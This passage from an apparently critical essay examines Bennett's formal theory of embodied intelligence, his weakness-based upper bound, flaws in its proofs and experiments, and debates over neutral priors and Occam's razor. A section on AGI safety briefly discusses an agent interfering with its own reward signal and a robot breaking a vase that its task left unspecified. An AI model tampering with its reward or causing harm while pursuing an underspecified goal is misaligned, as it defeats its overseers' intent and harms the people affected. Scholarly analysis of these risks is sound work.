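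The learner then looks for facts that all the interventions share and none of the observations contain. If the interventions are {b, h} and {b, h, r}, and the observations are {b} and {b, r}, the only such fact is h. This is a sensible way to discover what the interventions have in common, but something has to sort the cases into interventions and observations first. Bennett answers that living things are already attracted to some states and repelled by others, so a learner can start with this causal relation and work out what it connects. That might explain how an organism comes to recognise a dog that bites, but it doesn't make every correct policy a cause.

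One could keep the embodied approach but define interventions more strictly. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) starts with an agent's actions and the process they affect, then gives conditions under which an action sets the mechanism for one variable. Most low-level actions wouldn't count as meaningful interventions by themselves.

One could also reject the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, critics have long complained that manipulability theories of causation are circular and tie causation too closely to what people can manipulate. Bennett's states are also states of the whole environment, so there is nowhere outside it from which to intervene. But without the test, "causal intermediary" can mean little more than "correct policy". This is a problem for the claim that the best learner identifies what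 actually caused its examples, though not for an upper bound on behaviour, which needs only a way to pick out correct outputs.

### Whether the vocabulary brings the body back

A definition that leaves out mechanism may still depend on it through the choice of vocabulary. According to the thesis, every body has its own vocabulary, made up of the facts it can enact. A robot that can't turn left, for instance, has no statement for turning left. Bennett describes embodiment as the choice of a vocabulary, which changes with an agent's sensors, effectors or "internal degrees of freedom".

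A vocabulary can describe an agent's mechanism. One of the thesis's examples is a vocabulary that describes every configuration of every bit in a computer. Two machines with the same screen and keyboard but different memory chips would then have different vocabularies solely because their mechanisms differ. Bennett could reply that a vocabulary describes an interface. Reinforcement learning also has to list the possible actions and observations, and a bound on chess can mention the legal moves without assuming a mechanism. That reply works for a vocabulary of facts about cameras and wheels, but not for one that describes a computer's bits.

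The choice of vocabulary also has effects that have little to do with bodies. The natural rule for the room is "if the curtains are closed, the lamp is on", which the facts a and b can't express. This rule is the set of all states in which the curtains are open or the lamp is on. Adding this set to the vocabulary as c makes {a, c} true in exactly the same states as {a, b}, because closed curtains and the rule together guarantee that the lamp is on. If every output that guarantees a lit lamp is correct, the correct outputs are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}.

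With this vocabulary, no policy is correct. The policy {b} excludes {a, c}, and {c} excludes {a, b}. The policies { } and {a} still permit {a}, which leaves the lamp's state unspecified, and the other four exclude too much. Adding one fact has cut the number of correct policies from two to zero, even though the room and the desired behaviour haven't changed. We could make {b} correct by no longer counting {a, c} as correct, but then the task would depend on how somebody phrased the output. This happens because an extension is a collection of sets of facts, and two different sets of facts can describe the same states.

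Bennett accepts that results depend on the vocabulary. He writes that a new body changes which completions count, that this "is intended", and that different bodies have different upper bounds. This dependence is reasonable for comparing bodies, but it means the bound is not objective unless the choice of vocabulary can be eliminated.

He offers two ways to choose a vocabulary. The first derives each layer's vocabulary from the layer below, whose policy determines which facts are available above it. If the room follows {b}, the next layer up gets two facts, "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is on and the curtains are closed". But the lower layer's vocabulary must also come from a layer below it, and he maintains that nobody can know where the stack ends. The second way includes every set of states in the vocabulary, so that it isn't limited by a body. His final bound relies on this second way.

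### Whether it means anything to say that everything computes

One objection to pancomputationalism is that if every physical system computes, it may be trivial to say that any particular one does. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, traces this problem to an account of computation that Hilary Putnam put forward. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if somebody can match its physical states to the states of the computation so that they occur in the right order.

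It is very easy to label the states of a physical system so that it counts as running a program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and C, and a stone's temperature drifts slightly over four seconds. If we label the stone's condition A in the first and third seconds, B in the second and C in the fourth, the stone has run the program. Putnam offered a proof that every open physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. John Searle claimed that one could interpret the molecules in his wall as running WordStar, an early word processor.

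The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a real computation also requires causal regularities linking the physical states and an ability to handle inputs the system didn't receive, and the stone has neither.

Schweizer finds these conditions too strict. A person working through a rule book might toss a coin at each step and follow the rule only if it lands heads. If it lands heads every time, the person has done the computation, though no regularity guaranteed it. The ability to handle other inputs is a matter of degree. A six-digit pocket calculator can't add a million to a million, but most people would still say that it adds. Even a purpose-built device can be interpreted as performing more than one computation. If a circuit's output voltage is low only when both inputs are low, it computes "or" if high voltage stands for true, and "and" if low voltage does. Schweizer concludes that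 which computation a system performs depends on an observer, and that the difference between computers and stones is practical. We can fix the interpretation of a computer in advance and learn something from it, whereas somebody labelled the stone's states after watching what it did.

This harms Bennett's position less than one might expect, because a starting point can be trivially true without being defective. His "programs" are only sets of states, so his pancomputationalism claims only that things can be in different states. Bennett calls this the "loosest possible interpretation of computation".

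However, the vocabulary brings back the problem of the stone. Any set of states is a declarative program, so let s be the set of all states in which the stone has one of the exact arrangements of molecules that it had while the lamp was on. If s replaces b in the example, the stone is formally indistinguishable from the lamp. There are again four statements and two correct policies, and according to the record, the stone did its job every time the curtains were closed and the lamp was lit.

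Schweizer suggests that people who want a theory of the mind can avoid this problem by specifying the inputs and outputs physically. Under that rule, a stone can't pass the Turing test because it doesn't produce English sentences, and we aren't allowed to decode its warmth into sentences afterwards. Bennett could adopt the same rule by admitting only facts that a given body can enact. But that restriction made the vocabulary depend on the body, so the bound would be relative to that body too. Without the restriction, nearly anything can count as behaving correctly.

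The first option is less damaging for an upper bound than for a test of intelligence, because a maximum over all policies doesn't depend on which physical objects we credit with following them. But observers would disagree about how close a particular system had come to the maximum, and stones would sometimes score fairly well.

### Other ways to put the agent in its environment

Bennett knows of only one other attempt to formalise an alternative to computational dualism, "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012) by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. It describes a version of AIXI that the environment itself interprets, and it uses bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard of the best program for a given machine. Bennett calls it commendable but thinks traces of dualism remain. Another drawback for the present question is that its standard, though more realistic than AIXI, assumes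 a mechanism.

More recent work starts from the problem that AIXI cannot represent itself, or another agent like it, as part of the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they treat themselves as part of the world and can reason about other agents that think as they do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses reflective oracles to let agents consider environments that contain agents as powerful as themselves. Both papers fix this problem, but they still keep actions and observations separate, and neither identifies one prior as the right one.

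Another possibility is that the agent draws the boundary itself. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* compares interventions to antibodies, which maintain the boundary between a body and everything else at the molecular level. Similarly, treating an event as an intervention marks it as the subject's own. This resembles Bennett's idea that a learner discovers its own interventions. Both leave open what criterion the subject uses to decide that an event was an action.

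Bennett's approach needs no reference machine because it does not measure program length, but it does need a vocabulary and a set of tasks.

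## The bound set by the weakest correct policy

In the room example, the lamp should be on whenever the curtains are closed. The policies {b} ("the lamp is on") and {a, b} ("the curtains are closed and the lamp is on") are both correct, but only {a, b} constrains the curtains. Bennett argues that the best learner picks the correct policy that rules out the least, and he bases his upper bound on this choice.

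### Weakness and shortness

The *weakness* of a statement is the number of statements in its extension. In the room, the empty statement has a weakness of 4, {a} and {b} each have 2, and {a, b} has 1. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) offers the rule "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary" as an alternative to Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

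In Bennett's formalism, the length of a statement is the number of facts in it. Removing a fact makes a statement both shorter and weaker, so preferring shorter statements and preferring weaker ones often lead to the same choice. The choices can differ when neither statement contains the other. Bennett's informal example is "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out nearly everything, whereas a long speech can commit the speaker to nothing.

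His formal example has six complete descriptions of how things could be, with each letter standing for a fact: abcdjkz, ebcdk, afcdj, ebgdjkz, afchjk and efghjk. The inputs are ab and eb, which three of the descriptions complete. Of those three, the two that contain z are correct, and z and jk each pick out exactly those two. But jk is longer than z and weaker, because it occurs in four of the six descriptions and z in only two. The example contains a slip, because j alone is also correct, is as short as z, and occurs in five descriptions. Adding df as a third input with no correct output rules out j and restores the contrast between z and jk.

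Bennett calls simplicity a property of form and weakness a property of function, but weakness also depends on form. Suppose we add a third fact to the room, d, meaning "the curtains are closed and the lamp is on". Then {d} and {a, b} are true in exactly the same states, but {d} has a weakness of 4 and {a, b} a weakness of 2. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that length means nothing without a restricted vocabulary, because a single fact can always replace a longer statement. That is true if the replacement only has to hold in the same states. But Bennett defines two statements as equivalent if they have the same extension, and by that definition no two different statements are equivalent.

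### The 2023 proof

In this framework, learning means seeing some cases of a task and choosing a policy that also fits the rest. The cases seen form a *child* task. Its inputs are some of the inputs of a larger *parent* task, and all its correct outputs are also correct for the parent. A policy *generalises* if it is correct for the parent as well as the child. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) treats an organism's life so far as a child of the task of staying alive.

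Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, reasoning that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. His proof is roughly as follows.

1. Divide all statements into those that complete one of the child's inputs and those that don't.
2. In the first group, every policy that is correct for the child permits the same outputs, namely the correct ones.
3. So a weaker correct policy must permit more statements in the second group.
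4. If the second group has n statements and a policy permits m of them, the policy generalises to 2ᵐ out of 2ⁿ possible parents.
5. The weakest correct policy has the largest m, so it is the most likely to generalise.

For the lamp task, the second group contains { } and {b}. The policy {b} permits one of these, so its probability of generalising is 2/4. The policy {a, b} permits neither, so its probability is 1/4.

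### Counting the tasks by hand

The first three steps are sound, but step 4 doesn't count tasks as Bennett defines them. A task pairs a set of inputs with a set of correct outputs. For a given set of inputs, a policy permits one set of outputs, and it is correct only if that set is exactly the task's set of correct outputs. Every policy, weak or strong, is therefore correct for exactly one task per set of inputs.

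The room has four statements, which give 16 possible sets of inputs and 163 tasks. In a remark after the proof, Bennett extends his formula to tasks in general: a policy's chance of being correct is 2 to the power of its weakness, divided by 2 to the power of the number of statements. The table compares the formula's results with a count by hand. The last column uses a stricter reading of the definition, which requires a task to leave out at least one statement as an input and count at least one available output as wrong.

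| Policy | Weakness | Published formula | Tasks for which it is correct | Same, on the strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | 4 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 163 | 0 of 132 |
| {a} | 2 | 4 of 16 | 16 of 163 | 11 of 132 |
| {b} | 2 | 4 of 16 | 16 of 163 | 11 of 132 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 2 of 16 | 16 of 163 | 13 of 132 |

The formula implies that the empty policy is correct for every task. The lamp task is a counterexample because the empty policy permits {a}, which leaves the lamp out. All four policies do equally well on the ordinary reading, but weaker policies do worse on the strict one. Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to "Is Complexity An Illusion?"*, reads the definition strictly and notes that the empty policy, the weakest of all, is then never correct.

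Learning from a child doesn't change this. The lamp task has one input, {a}, and the seven larger sets of inputs that contain it give 42 possible parents. The policies {b} and {a, b} are each correct for seven of these parents, one for each set of inputs. On the strict reading, each is correct for six. The same argument works for any child in any finite vocabulary, so if all parents are equally likely, choosing the weakest correct policy has no advantage.

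Bennett defines a method's sample efficiency by comparing how it ranks each pair of policies with their actual chances of generalising. With 16 tasks for each of the four policies, a method that ranked them all as equal would make no mistakes, while ranking them by weakness would produce five.

He also argues that weakness is necessary for generalising. A policy can't be correct if its extension is smaller than the set of correct outputs, so he concludes that the policy with the largest extension has the best chance of generalising. But a policy can also fail by permitting incorrect outputs.

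### The revised proof

Bennett has since changed the proof. In his thesis, he thanks Nora Belrose for pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks, which he calls a significant error and says he has now corrected. The new version counts all tasks with the same correct outputs as one task, whatever their inputs. He reasons that moving between two such tasks means pursuing the same goal in different circumstances.

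This does help weaker policies in the room. Some parents of the lamp task have the single correct output {a, b}, and others have the correct outputs {b} and {a, b}. The policy {b} is correct for some parents of each kind, so it counts twice. The policy {a, b} is correct only for parents of the first kind, so it counts once.

However, tasks in the same group can have different correct policies. Suppose the only correct output is {a, b}. The policy {b} is correct if the inputs are {a} and {a, b}, but not if they are {a} and {b}, because it then also permits the output {b}. Counting groups also replaces the assumption that every task is equally likely with the assumption that every set of correct outputs is. The two assumptions differ because some sets belong to many more tasks than others.

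Even when we count groups, 2ᵐ is generally too high because the formula treats outputs as independent. If a policy permits an available output, it also permits every fuller version of that output, so a task that counts the output as correct and a fuller version as wrong makes the policy incorrect.

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the policies {y} and {z} both fit a child task whose only correct output is {y, z}, and which also has an input compatible with neither policy. The fact y is compatible with any combination of three other facts, all of which are incompatible with z. The fact z is compatible with any one of five others, all of which are incompatible with y and with each other. Then {y} has a weakness of 9 and {z} only 7, but {z} is correct for parents with 33 different sets of correct outputs, and {y} for parents with only 20.

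### What the formula does measure

Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether a later task will require each of the n unseen statements. A policy that permits m of them then has a 2ᵐ/2ⁿ chance of excluding nothing required, which is 1/2 for {b} and 1/4 for {a, b}. If the policy must also permit nothing that turns out to be wrong, it has to match both tosses, so {b} and {a, b} each have a chance of 1/4 and the fraction 2ᵐ/2ⁿ no longer applies to both.

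A doorman who must never turn away a guest should admit everyone he hasn't been told to exclude. If he must also keep out every stranger, and half of the people he knows nothing about are strangers, admitting all of them is no better than any other rule.

So weakness is a good guide to choosing a policy when excluding something useful does more harm than permitting something wrong. This may often be true, but Bennett's definition of a correct policy treats both as failures. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) drops the assumption that tasks are uniformly distributed and instead derives the advantage of weakness from an assumption about unseen requirements.

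### The experiments

Bennett also tested weakness against shortness on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer. The input bits can encode two numbers from 0 to 3, so 10110101 could represent 2 + 3 = 5. Each operation has 16 correct strings.

In each trial, a program removed the bit at one position from all 16 strings, and the task was to restore it. The program took between 4 and 14 correct strings as examples, then found the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them. A policy generalised if it restored all 16 strings and permitted no wrong ones. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples and reported these rates:

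| Examples | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With 14 examples, the advantage of weakness far exceeds the margins of error, which are at most about 0.11, but with six examples of addition, the two rates are too close to tell apart.

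Bennett summarises the results as weakness generalising at 110–500% of the rate of shortness. The 500% figure comes from rates of 0.05 and 0.01, which would be about thirteen successes against three in 256 trials. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describe the same figures as a 110–500% improvement, which overstates them because a rate 1.1 times as high is a 10% improvement.

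He also measured the average share of the 16 correct strings that each policy recovered. With 14 examples of addition, this was 98% for the weakest policy and 91% for the shortest. But this measure doesn't count the wrong strings a policy permits, so a policy that permitted everything would score 100%. The generalisation rates don't have this bias, so they are better evidence.

The experiments show that choosing weak policies can work much better than choosing short ones, at least for these two operations and this measure of length. They don't test the theorem, because Bennett chose the tasks rather than drawing them uniformly from all possible tasks. Addition follows a rule that connects the cases a learner has seen with those it hasn't. A task drawn at random usually has no such rule, so a learner who knew 14 of the answers could infer almost nothing about the other two.

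The experiments also do not show that weakness is the best possible method. Bennett compared it with only one alternative. Even with 14 of the 16 strings as examples, the weakest policy failed to generalise in about a third of the addition trials. A learner biased towards arithmetic from the start might do better.

### From the best policy to the best vocabulary

Bennett's upper bound for a fixed vocabulary is the weakest correct policy. But a better vocabulary might allow a better policy, so he extends the bound to cover the choice of vocabulary.

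He measures how much a task rewards intelligence by its *utility of intelligence*, which is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs:

utility = max(|E_π|) − |O|

Here π ranges over the correct policies, E_π is the extension of π, and O is the set of correct outputs. The bars give the number of statements in a set. For the lamp task, the weakest correct policy has a weakness of 2 and there is one correct output, so the utility is 1. When a task has low utility, there is little to gain from choosing well among correct policies. Bennett suggests driving as an example, since making a person more intelligent is unlikely to make them a better driver.

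To compare vocabularies, he needs a task that doesn't depend on any of them. His *uninstantiated task* is a function that takes a vocabulary and returns a version of the task in that vocabulary. For example, "keep the room bright" would become one task for a robot with a light sensor and another for a robot that can only tell whether a switch is on. The 2024 definition lets the function return any version that is a child of the full task. The thesis requires the highest-level one, so the function can't return a needlessly small part of the task.

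Proposition 1 then states the bound. Given an uninstantiated task, the most intelligent choice is the vocabulary that maximises its utility, together with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. The proof uses the 2023 result that weaker policies are more likely to generalise, both to choose the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policy and to choose that policy.

The counting problem affects this argument too. A separate problem is that the 2023 proof only compares policies within one vocabulary. Suppose we add facts to the room that are unrelated to the lamp, such as "it is raining", and that any combination of them can be true. The task is still to have the lamp on when the curtains are closed, and {b} is still the weakest correct policy. The last column below shows the chance that {b} generalises, according to Bennett's formula.

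| Irrelevant facts added | Weakness of {b} | Correct outputs | Utility | Chance of generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 1/256 |

Each extra fact doubles the utility but squares the chance of generalising, which makes that chance smaller. So maximising utility over vocabularies doesn't maximise the chance of generalising, even if the formula is right. Bennett might reply that the chances aren't comparable, because a larger vocabulary has more possible tasks. But then he needs some other reason, for Proposition 1, to prefer the vocabulary with the highest utility. He acknowledges that, beyond a certain point, utility can rise without changing the weakest correct policies.

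### Tasks with no correct policy

The bound also assumes that the task has a correct policy. Simmons shows that some very simple tasks have none. In his example, a classifier should label a red box "red" and a blue box "blue". He represents this task with four facts, two for the colours and two for the labels, then checks all 16 possible policies and finds that none is correct.

A policy permits only outputs that contain it, so a correct policy must be part of every correct output. The outputs "red box, labelled red" and "blue box, labelled blue" have no facts in common, so the only policy contained in both is the empty one, which also permits the wrong labels. For similar reasons, 113 of the 163 tasks in the room have no correct policy.

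Simmons suggests that a policy for several classes could be a set of statements, one for each class. Bennett replies in his thesis that there is no need to worry, because a task with two classes is the parent of two tasks with one class each. He says one can add a fact that discriminates between the classes, and that any correct policy for the larger task must classify both correctly. But this doesn't show that such a policy exists. An extra fact such as "the label matches the colour" helps only if every correct output must include it, and then "red box, labelled red" would count as wrong unless it also stated that the label matches the colour.

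The thesis also claims that a correct policy always exists when the vocabulary is unrestricted. Simmons's task is a counterexample to this too, because adding facts to the vocabulary doesn't give his two correct outputs anything in common.

### The unrestricted vocabulary

Bennett places the bound at P, the vocabulary that contains every set of states. A body's vocabulary includes only some facts, so it may lack those needed to state the weakest correct policy for a task. P contains every fact in every vocabulary, and Bennett concludes that utility reaches its maximum there.

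This works only if weakness can distinguish between policies in P. Since Bennett assumes infinitely many states, P is infinite, and so is the extension of every policy made of finitely many facts. Some infinite sets are larger than others, but these extensions are all the same size. Similarly, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair each whole number with its double. So if {b} and {a, b} are both correct in P, neither is weaker, and the rule for choosing between them doesn't select either.

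Utility fails as well, because its formula subtracts one size from another, and subtracting one infinite size from another of the same size has no definite result. The thesis also defines utility as a natural number, which rules out infinite values. Bennett can't avoid the problem by using only finite vocabularies, because adding irrelevant facts to the room raises the utility without limit. Somebody choosing a vocabulary by its utility could always do better with a larger one, just as the agent always gains by waiting once more before taking the reward.

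There are two ways around this. One is to assume that the world has finitely many states, so that every extension is finite and, if there are any correct policies, one of them is the weakest. The other is to replace counting with a measure, which can give infinite sets different sizes. Measured by length, for instance, the interval from 0 to 2 is twice as large as the interval from 0 to 1, although both contain the same infinite number of points. *The Wrong Razor* proposes a measure-based quantity, "μ-weakness", for continuous settings, and reports that changing the coordinates leaves it unchanged. But the same points can have many different measures, so unless something singles out one of them, the bound depends on the choice of measure instead of the choice of vocabulary.

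Bennett says that the bound is unattainable in practice, since we can build only systems with finite vocabularies. As a finite vocabulary grows, searching it for the weakest correct policy also quickly becomes impossible. If every combination of facts can be true, ten facts give 1,024 statements, fifty give about 10¹⁵, and three hundred give about 10⁹⁰. Bennett therefore recommends increasing utility while keeping the vocabulary small. In the 2025 survey he adds that optimising hardware in this way means searching an infinite space of possible bodies, by trial and error or by selection.

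If the vocabulary is finite and the task has a correct policy, at least one correct policy is weakest, meaning that no other correct policy leaves more possibilities open. This gives a more modest bound that doesn't assume a mechanism. But it limits how weak a correct policy can be rather than how successful, and it depends on which facts the vocabulary contains and how they divide up the world.

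### Whether the bound makes AGI safer

Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. He argues that physical embodiment severely restricts what any system can do, and that existing research on the risks assumes computational dualism.

The claim about limits is true in comparison with AIXI, which no physical system can match. But people have finite vocabularies too, and a bound that nobody can reach doesn't determine whether finite machines could surpass people slightly or vastly.

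A more limited system also isn't necessarily safer. A system can do great harm without being near the best possible, if it is better than people at the things that matter or if people have given it control of something dangerous. Limits on learning can even make a system less safe. A policy that fits every example and then fails in a new situation is a familiar cause of accidents, and on Bennett's account, a system with a poor vocabulary should fail this way more often.

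Choosing the weakest policy may make a system less safe. Suppose somebody trains a cleaning robot with examples of clean and dirty floors, none of which involves a vase. The weakest policy that fits the examples requires a clean floor but leaves open what happens to a vase, even if the owner cares about it. Bennett could reply that a robot that breaks vases isn't behaving correctly, so the task should have excluded breaking them. But his formalism takes the set of correct outputs as given, and specifying that set is much of the difficulty in making such a robot safe.

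A better argument for safety might start from Bennett's all-or-nothing standard of correctness. A system that only has to meet this standard may have less reason to go to extremes than one that always tries to get more reward. But that argument doesn't need the upper bound, and somebody could still set the standard dangerously high.

Rejecting computational dualism doesn't remove the risks either. On these risks, Bennett cites a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. An agent that interfered with its reward would be acting on a sensor, a cable or a person, and it could do so only because it was part of the same physical world.

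## Whether any weighting of tasks is neutral

Legg and Hutter's bound gives simpler environments more weight, and Bennett's 2023 proof gives every task the same weight. Even equal weighting, which seems neutral, requires a choice, because there is more than one way to weight things equally. Under the most natural kind, no learner does better than any other.

### No free lunch

Suppose a forager finds four kinds of berry, tries two of them, and learns that both are edible. Each of the other two may be edible or poisonous, which leaves four possibilities. The table shows how many of the untried kinds each of three rules would classify correctly.

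| Third and fourth berries | "All are edible" | "The rest are poisonous" | "Third edible, fourth poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Edible, poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisonous, edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any other rule would also get one right on average, because each untried berry is edible in half of the possibilities. The computer scientist David Wolpert published general theorems of this kind about learning from examples in 1996, and a version for optimisation with William Macready in 1997. The optimisation version applies to searching for the highest point in an unknown landscape, for example. If every possible landscape counts equally and no method checks the same spot twice, walking uphill finds high ground no faster than walking downhill. *Reality as Simplicity* (2009) concludes that Occam's razor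 doesn't follow without assumptions about the possible algorithms and data.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. We know only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Even if we consider only formulas no higher than cubic, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, 19 formulas fit and each gives a different answer for 0. A preference for straight lines selects 0, the answer most people would expect, while an equally strict preference for formulas that begin x³ − 4x² selects 9.

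We can't learn from experience which preference to start with, because the same counting applies to learning how to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one of these functions. Each day the creatures are tested on a number, and any creature whose function gives the wrong answer dies. After three days, all the survivors have functions that give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day.

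The argument extends to policies. Suppose that after every history each action is equally likely to bring a reward of 0 or 1, independently of everything else. Then every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 in every round. This equal weighting sets an upper bound, but a policy of doing nothing reaches it. The hand count for the room with the lamp gave a similar result, with each of the four policies correct for 16 of the 163 tasks.

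### What counts as equal

The forager could also treat each possible *number* of edible kinds, from none to four, as equally likely, and divide each number's share equally among the arrangements that have it. One arrangement has four edible kinds, so it gets a fifth of the weight. Four arrangements have three edible kinds, so each gets a twentieth. After two edible berries, the chance that the third is edible is now 3/4, so the rule "all are edible" gets 1.5 of the remaining two right on average, and "the rest are poisonous" gets 0.5.

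If the weighting is uniform over arrangements, the forager can learn nothing, but if it is uniform over numbers, the past is a good guide to the future. The berries themselves don't determine which weighting is right.

Similar trouble arises with quantities that vary continuously. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 10% chance that it is below 0.1. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* starts from a uniform prior like this one but later finds that the natural prior is not uniform in the parameters. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, interprets an alternative, Jeffreys' prior, as uniform over the distributions themselves. It spaces coins by how easily they can be told apart by tossing them. Coins that land heads 1% and 2% of the time are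 easier to tell apart than coins that do so 50% and 51% of the time, so Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to coins whose probability of heads is near 0 or 1. The chance that this probability is below 0.1 rises to about 20%.

Jeffreys' prior is one of the better candidates for neutrality, because it gives the same answer whether we describe a coin by its probability of heads or by its odds. But somebody still has to choose the family of distributions, and the prior depends on the experiment. The Jeffreys' prior for tossing a coin until it first lands heads is different from the one for tossing it ten times.

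Even a preference for simplicity can be a uniform weighting. *Why Occam's Razor* starts with all infinite strings of bits and treats them as equally likely. An observer reads only as much of a string as it needs to get a meaning. If the first three bits are enough, they give that meaning to an eighth of all strings, and each further bit needed halves the share. Equal weights on descriptions therefore give a universal prior over the things they describe. One can defend Legg and Hutter's weights, at least roughly, as equal treatment of random programs.

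Bennett justified weighting tasks equally on the grounds that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. But his corrected proof gives equal weights to sets of correct outputs. In the room, 16 tasks have no correct output, and only 8 have every statement as a correct output. Weighting tasks equally makes the first kind twice as likely as the second, while weighting sets of outputs equally makes the two kinds equally likely. Refusing to favour any goal therefore doesn't determine which weighting to use, and only weighting sets of outputs equally gives weak policies any advantage in the room.

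An unequal distribution of tasks might also simply describe the goals of the agents in an environment. Animals, for example, try to find food far more often than they try to avoid it, and this doesn't require any bias in the laws of nature.

### Any preference can look like simplicity

In *The Wrong Razor* (April 2026, revised June 2026), Bennett argues that simplicity can't supply the missing weights either. The central claim is that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some *prefix-free* code. In such a code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where each one ends.

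The derivation is short:

1. Give a hypothesis with prior probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number.
2. A simplicity prior gives a codeword of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ. Because of the rounding, this weight is at most p and more than half of p.
3. The weights therefore add up to at most 1. A standard result, Kraft's inequality, guarantees that a prefix-free code with these lengths exists.

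For three hypotheses with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives:

| Prior | log₂(1/prior) | Code length | Codeword | Simplicity weight | Prior ÷ weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 3 | 110 | 0.125 | 1.6 |

Someone who favours the third hypothesis can exchange the codewords 0 and 110, and can then say that the third hypothesis is the simplest.

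Defenders of universal induction accept this. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same construction and remark that simplicity appears to be "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, agree that "there is no encoding-invariant fact about which models are simple". Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, because even a family of curves with one parameter can be extremely flexible. The curves y = sin(αx) have only the parameter α, but for any number of points, there is a set of that size for which they can match every possible labelling.

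The result lets someone choose the code after choosing the prior. Simplicity still has meaning when someone fixes a language before looking at the hypotheses. Preferring short descriptions is then a real claim, though it is only as neutral as the language.

The April version returns to Bennett's earlier argument that if no way of describing the world is privileged, length no longer distinguishes between hypotheses. A rule based only on length would then have to weight all the hypotheses equally, which brings back the problems of uniform weights.

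### What survives recoding

According to *The Wrong Razor*, the quantity that stays the same under every recoding is weakness, or how much a policy leaves open. Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, renames it "freedom" because people hated the old name, and gives a formula for it. If a policy permits *a* outputs in a situation, there are 2ᵃ − 1 ways to keep at least one of them. The policy's freedom is the product of these numbers over all situations.

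Freedom doesn't change if we rewrite a system's internal code without changing the outputs it can produce, which is useful for a bound that assumes no mechanism. But it changes if we describe the outputs differently. Suppose one policy permits only pizza for dinner and another permits pasta or soup. Their freedoms are 1 and 3. If we now distinguish four kinds of pizza, all of which the first policy permits, its freedom rises to 15 while the other's stays at 3. Their ranking has reversed, although both policies permit the same dinners as before. Bennett acknowledges that changing the language changes the value, and says comparisons require one fixed language.

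Counting is also a weighting, because it gives every object equal value. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (Goertzel and Lauritzen, 2026) generalises weakness by giving each object a value, so that a hypothesis scores according to the values of the pairs it fails to distinguish. In one version the values are probabilities, and the score is the chance that the hypothesis can't distinguish two objects drawn at random. For three objects with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a hypothesis that merges the first two scores 0.68, and one that merges the last two scores 0.5. With equal probabilities, both would score 5/9.

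### Exchangeable requirements

The new premise in *The Wrong Razor* is that unseen requirements are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two unseen outputs doesn't change the probabilities. Outputs may be likely or unlikely to become requirements, and requirements may come in clusters, but no output is special in advance. Both of the forager's weightings are exchangeable, so the premise doesn't determine which one to use.

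Exchangeability does favour weak policies if a policy only has to permit every output that a later task requires. Suppose there are four unseen outputs and the task requires two of them, with all six possible pairs equally likely. A policy that permits two of the four outputs has a 1/6 probability of permitting both required outputs, one that permits three has a 1/2 probability, and one that permits all four always does. Permitting more outputs never lowers the probability of success, however many the task requires.

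If tasks can only require outputs, a policy can't lose by permitting more, whatever the probabilities are. Exchangeability then matters only for comparing two policies that each permit something the other doesn't. If tasks can also forbid outputs, exchangeability no longer favours weak policies. Suppose each of three unseen outputs independently has a 20% chance of being necessary and an 80% chance of being forbidden. These probabilities are also exchangeable, but a policy that permits none of the three outputs is right with probability 0.512, and one that permits all three is right with probability 0.008.

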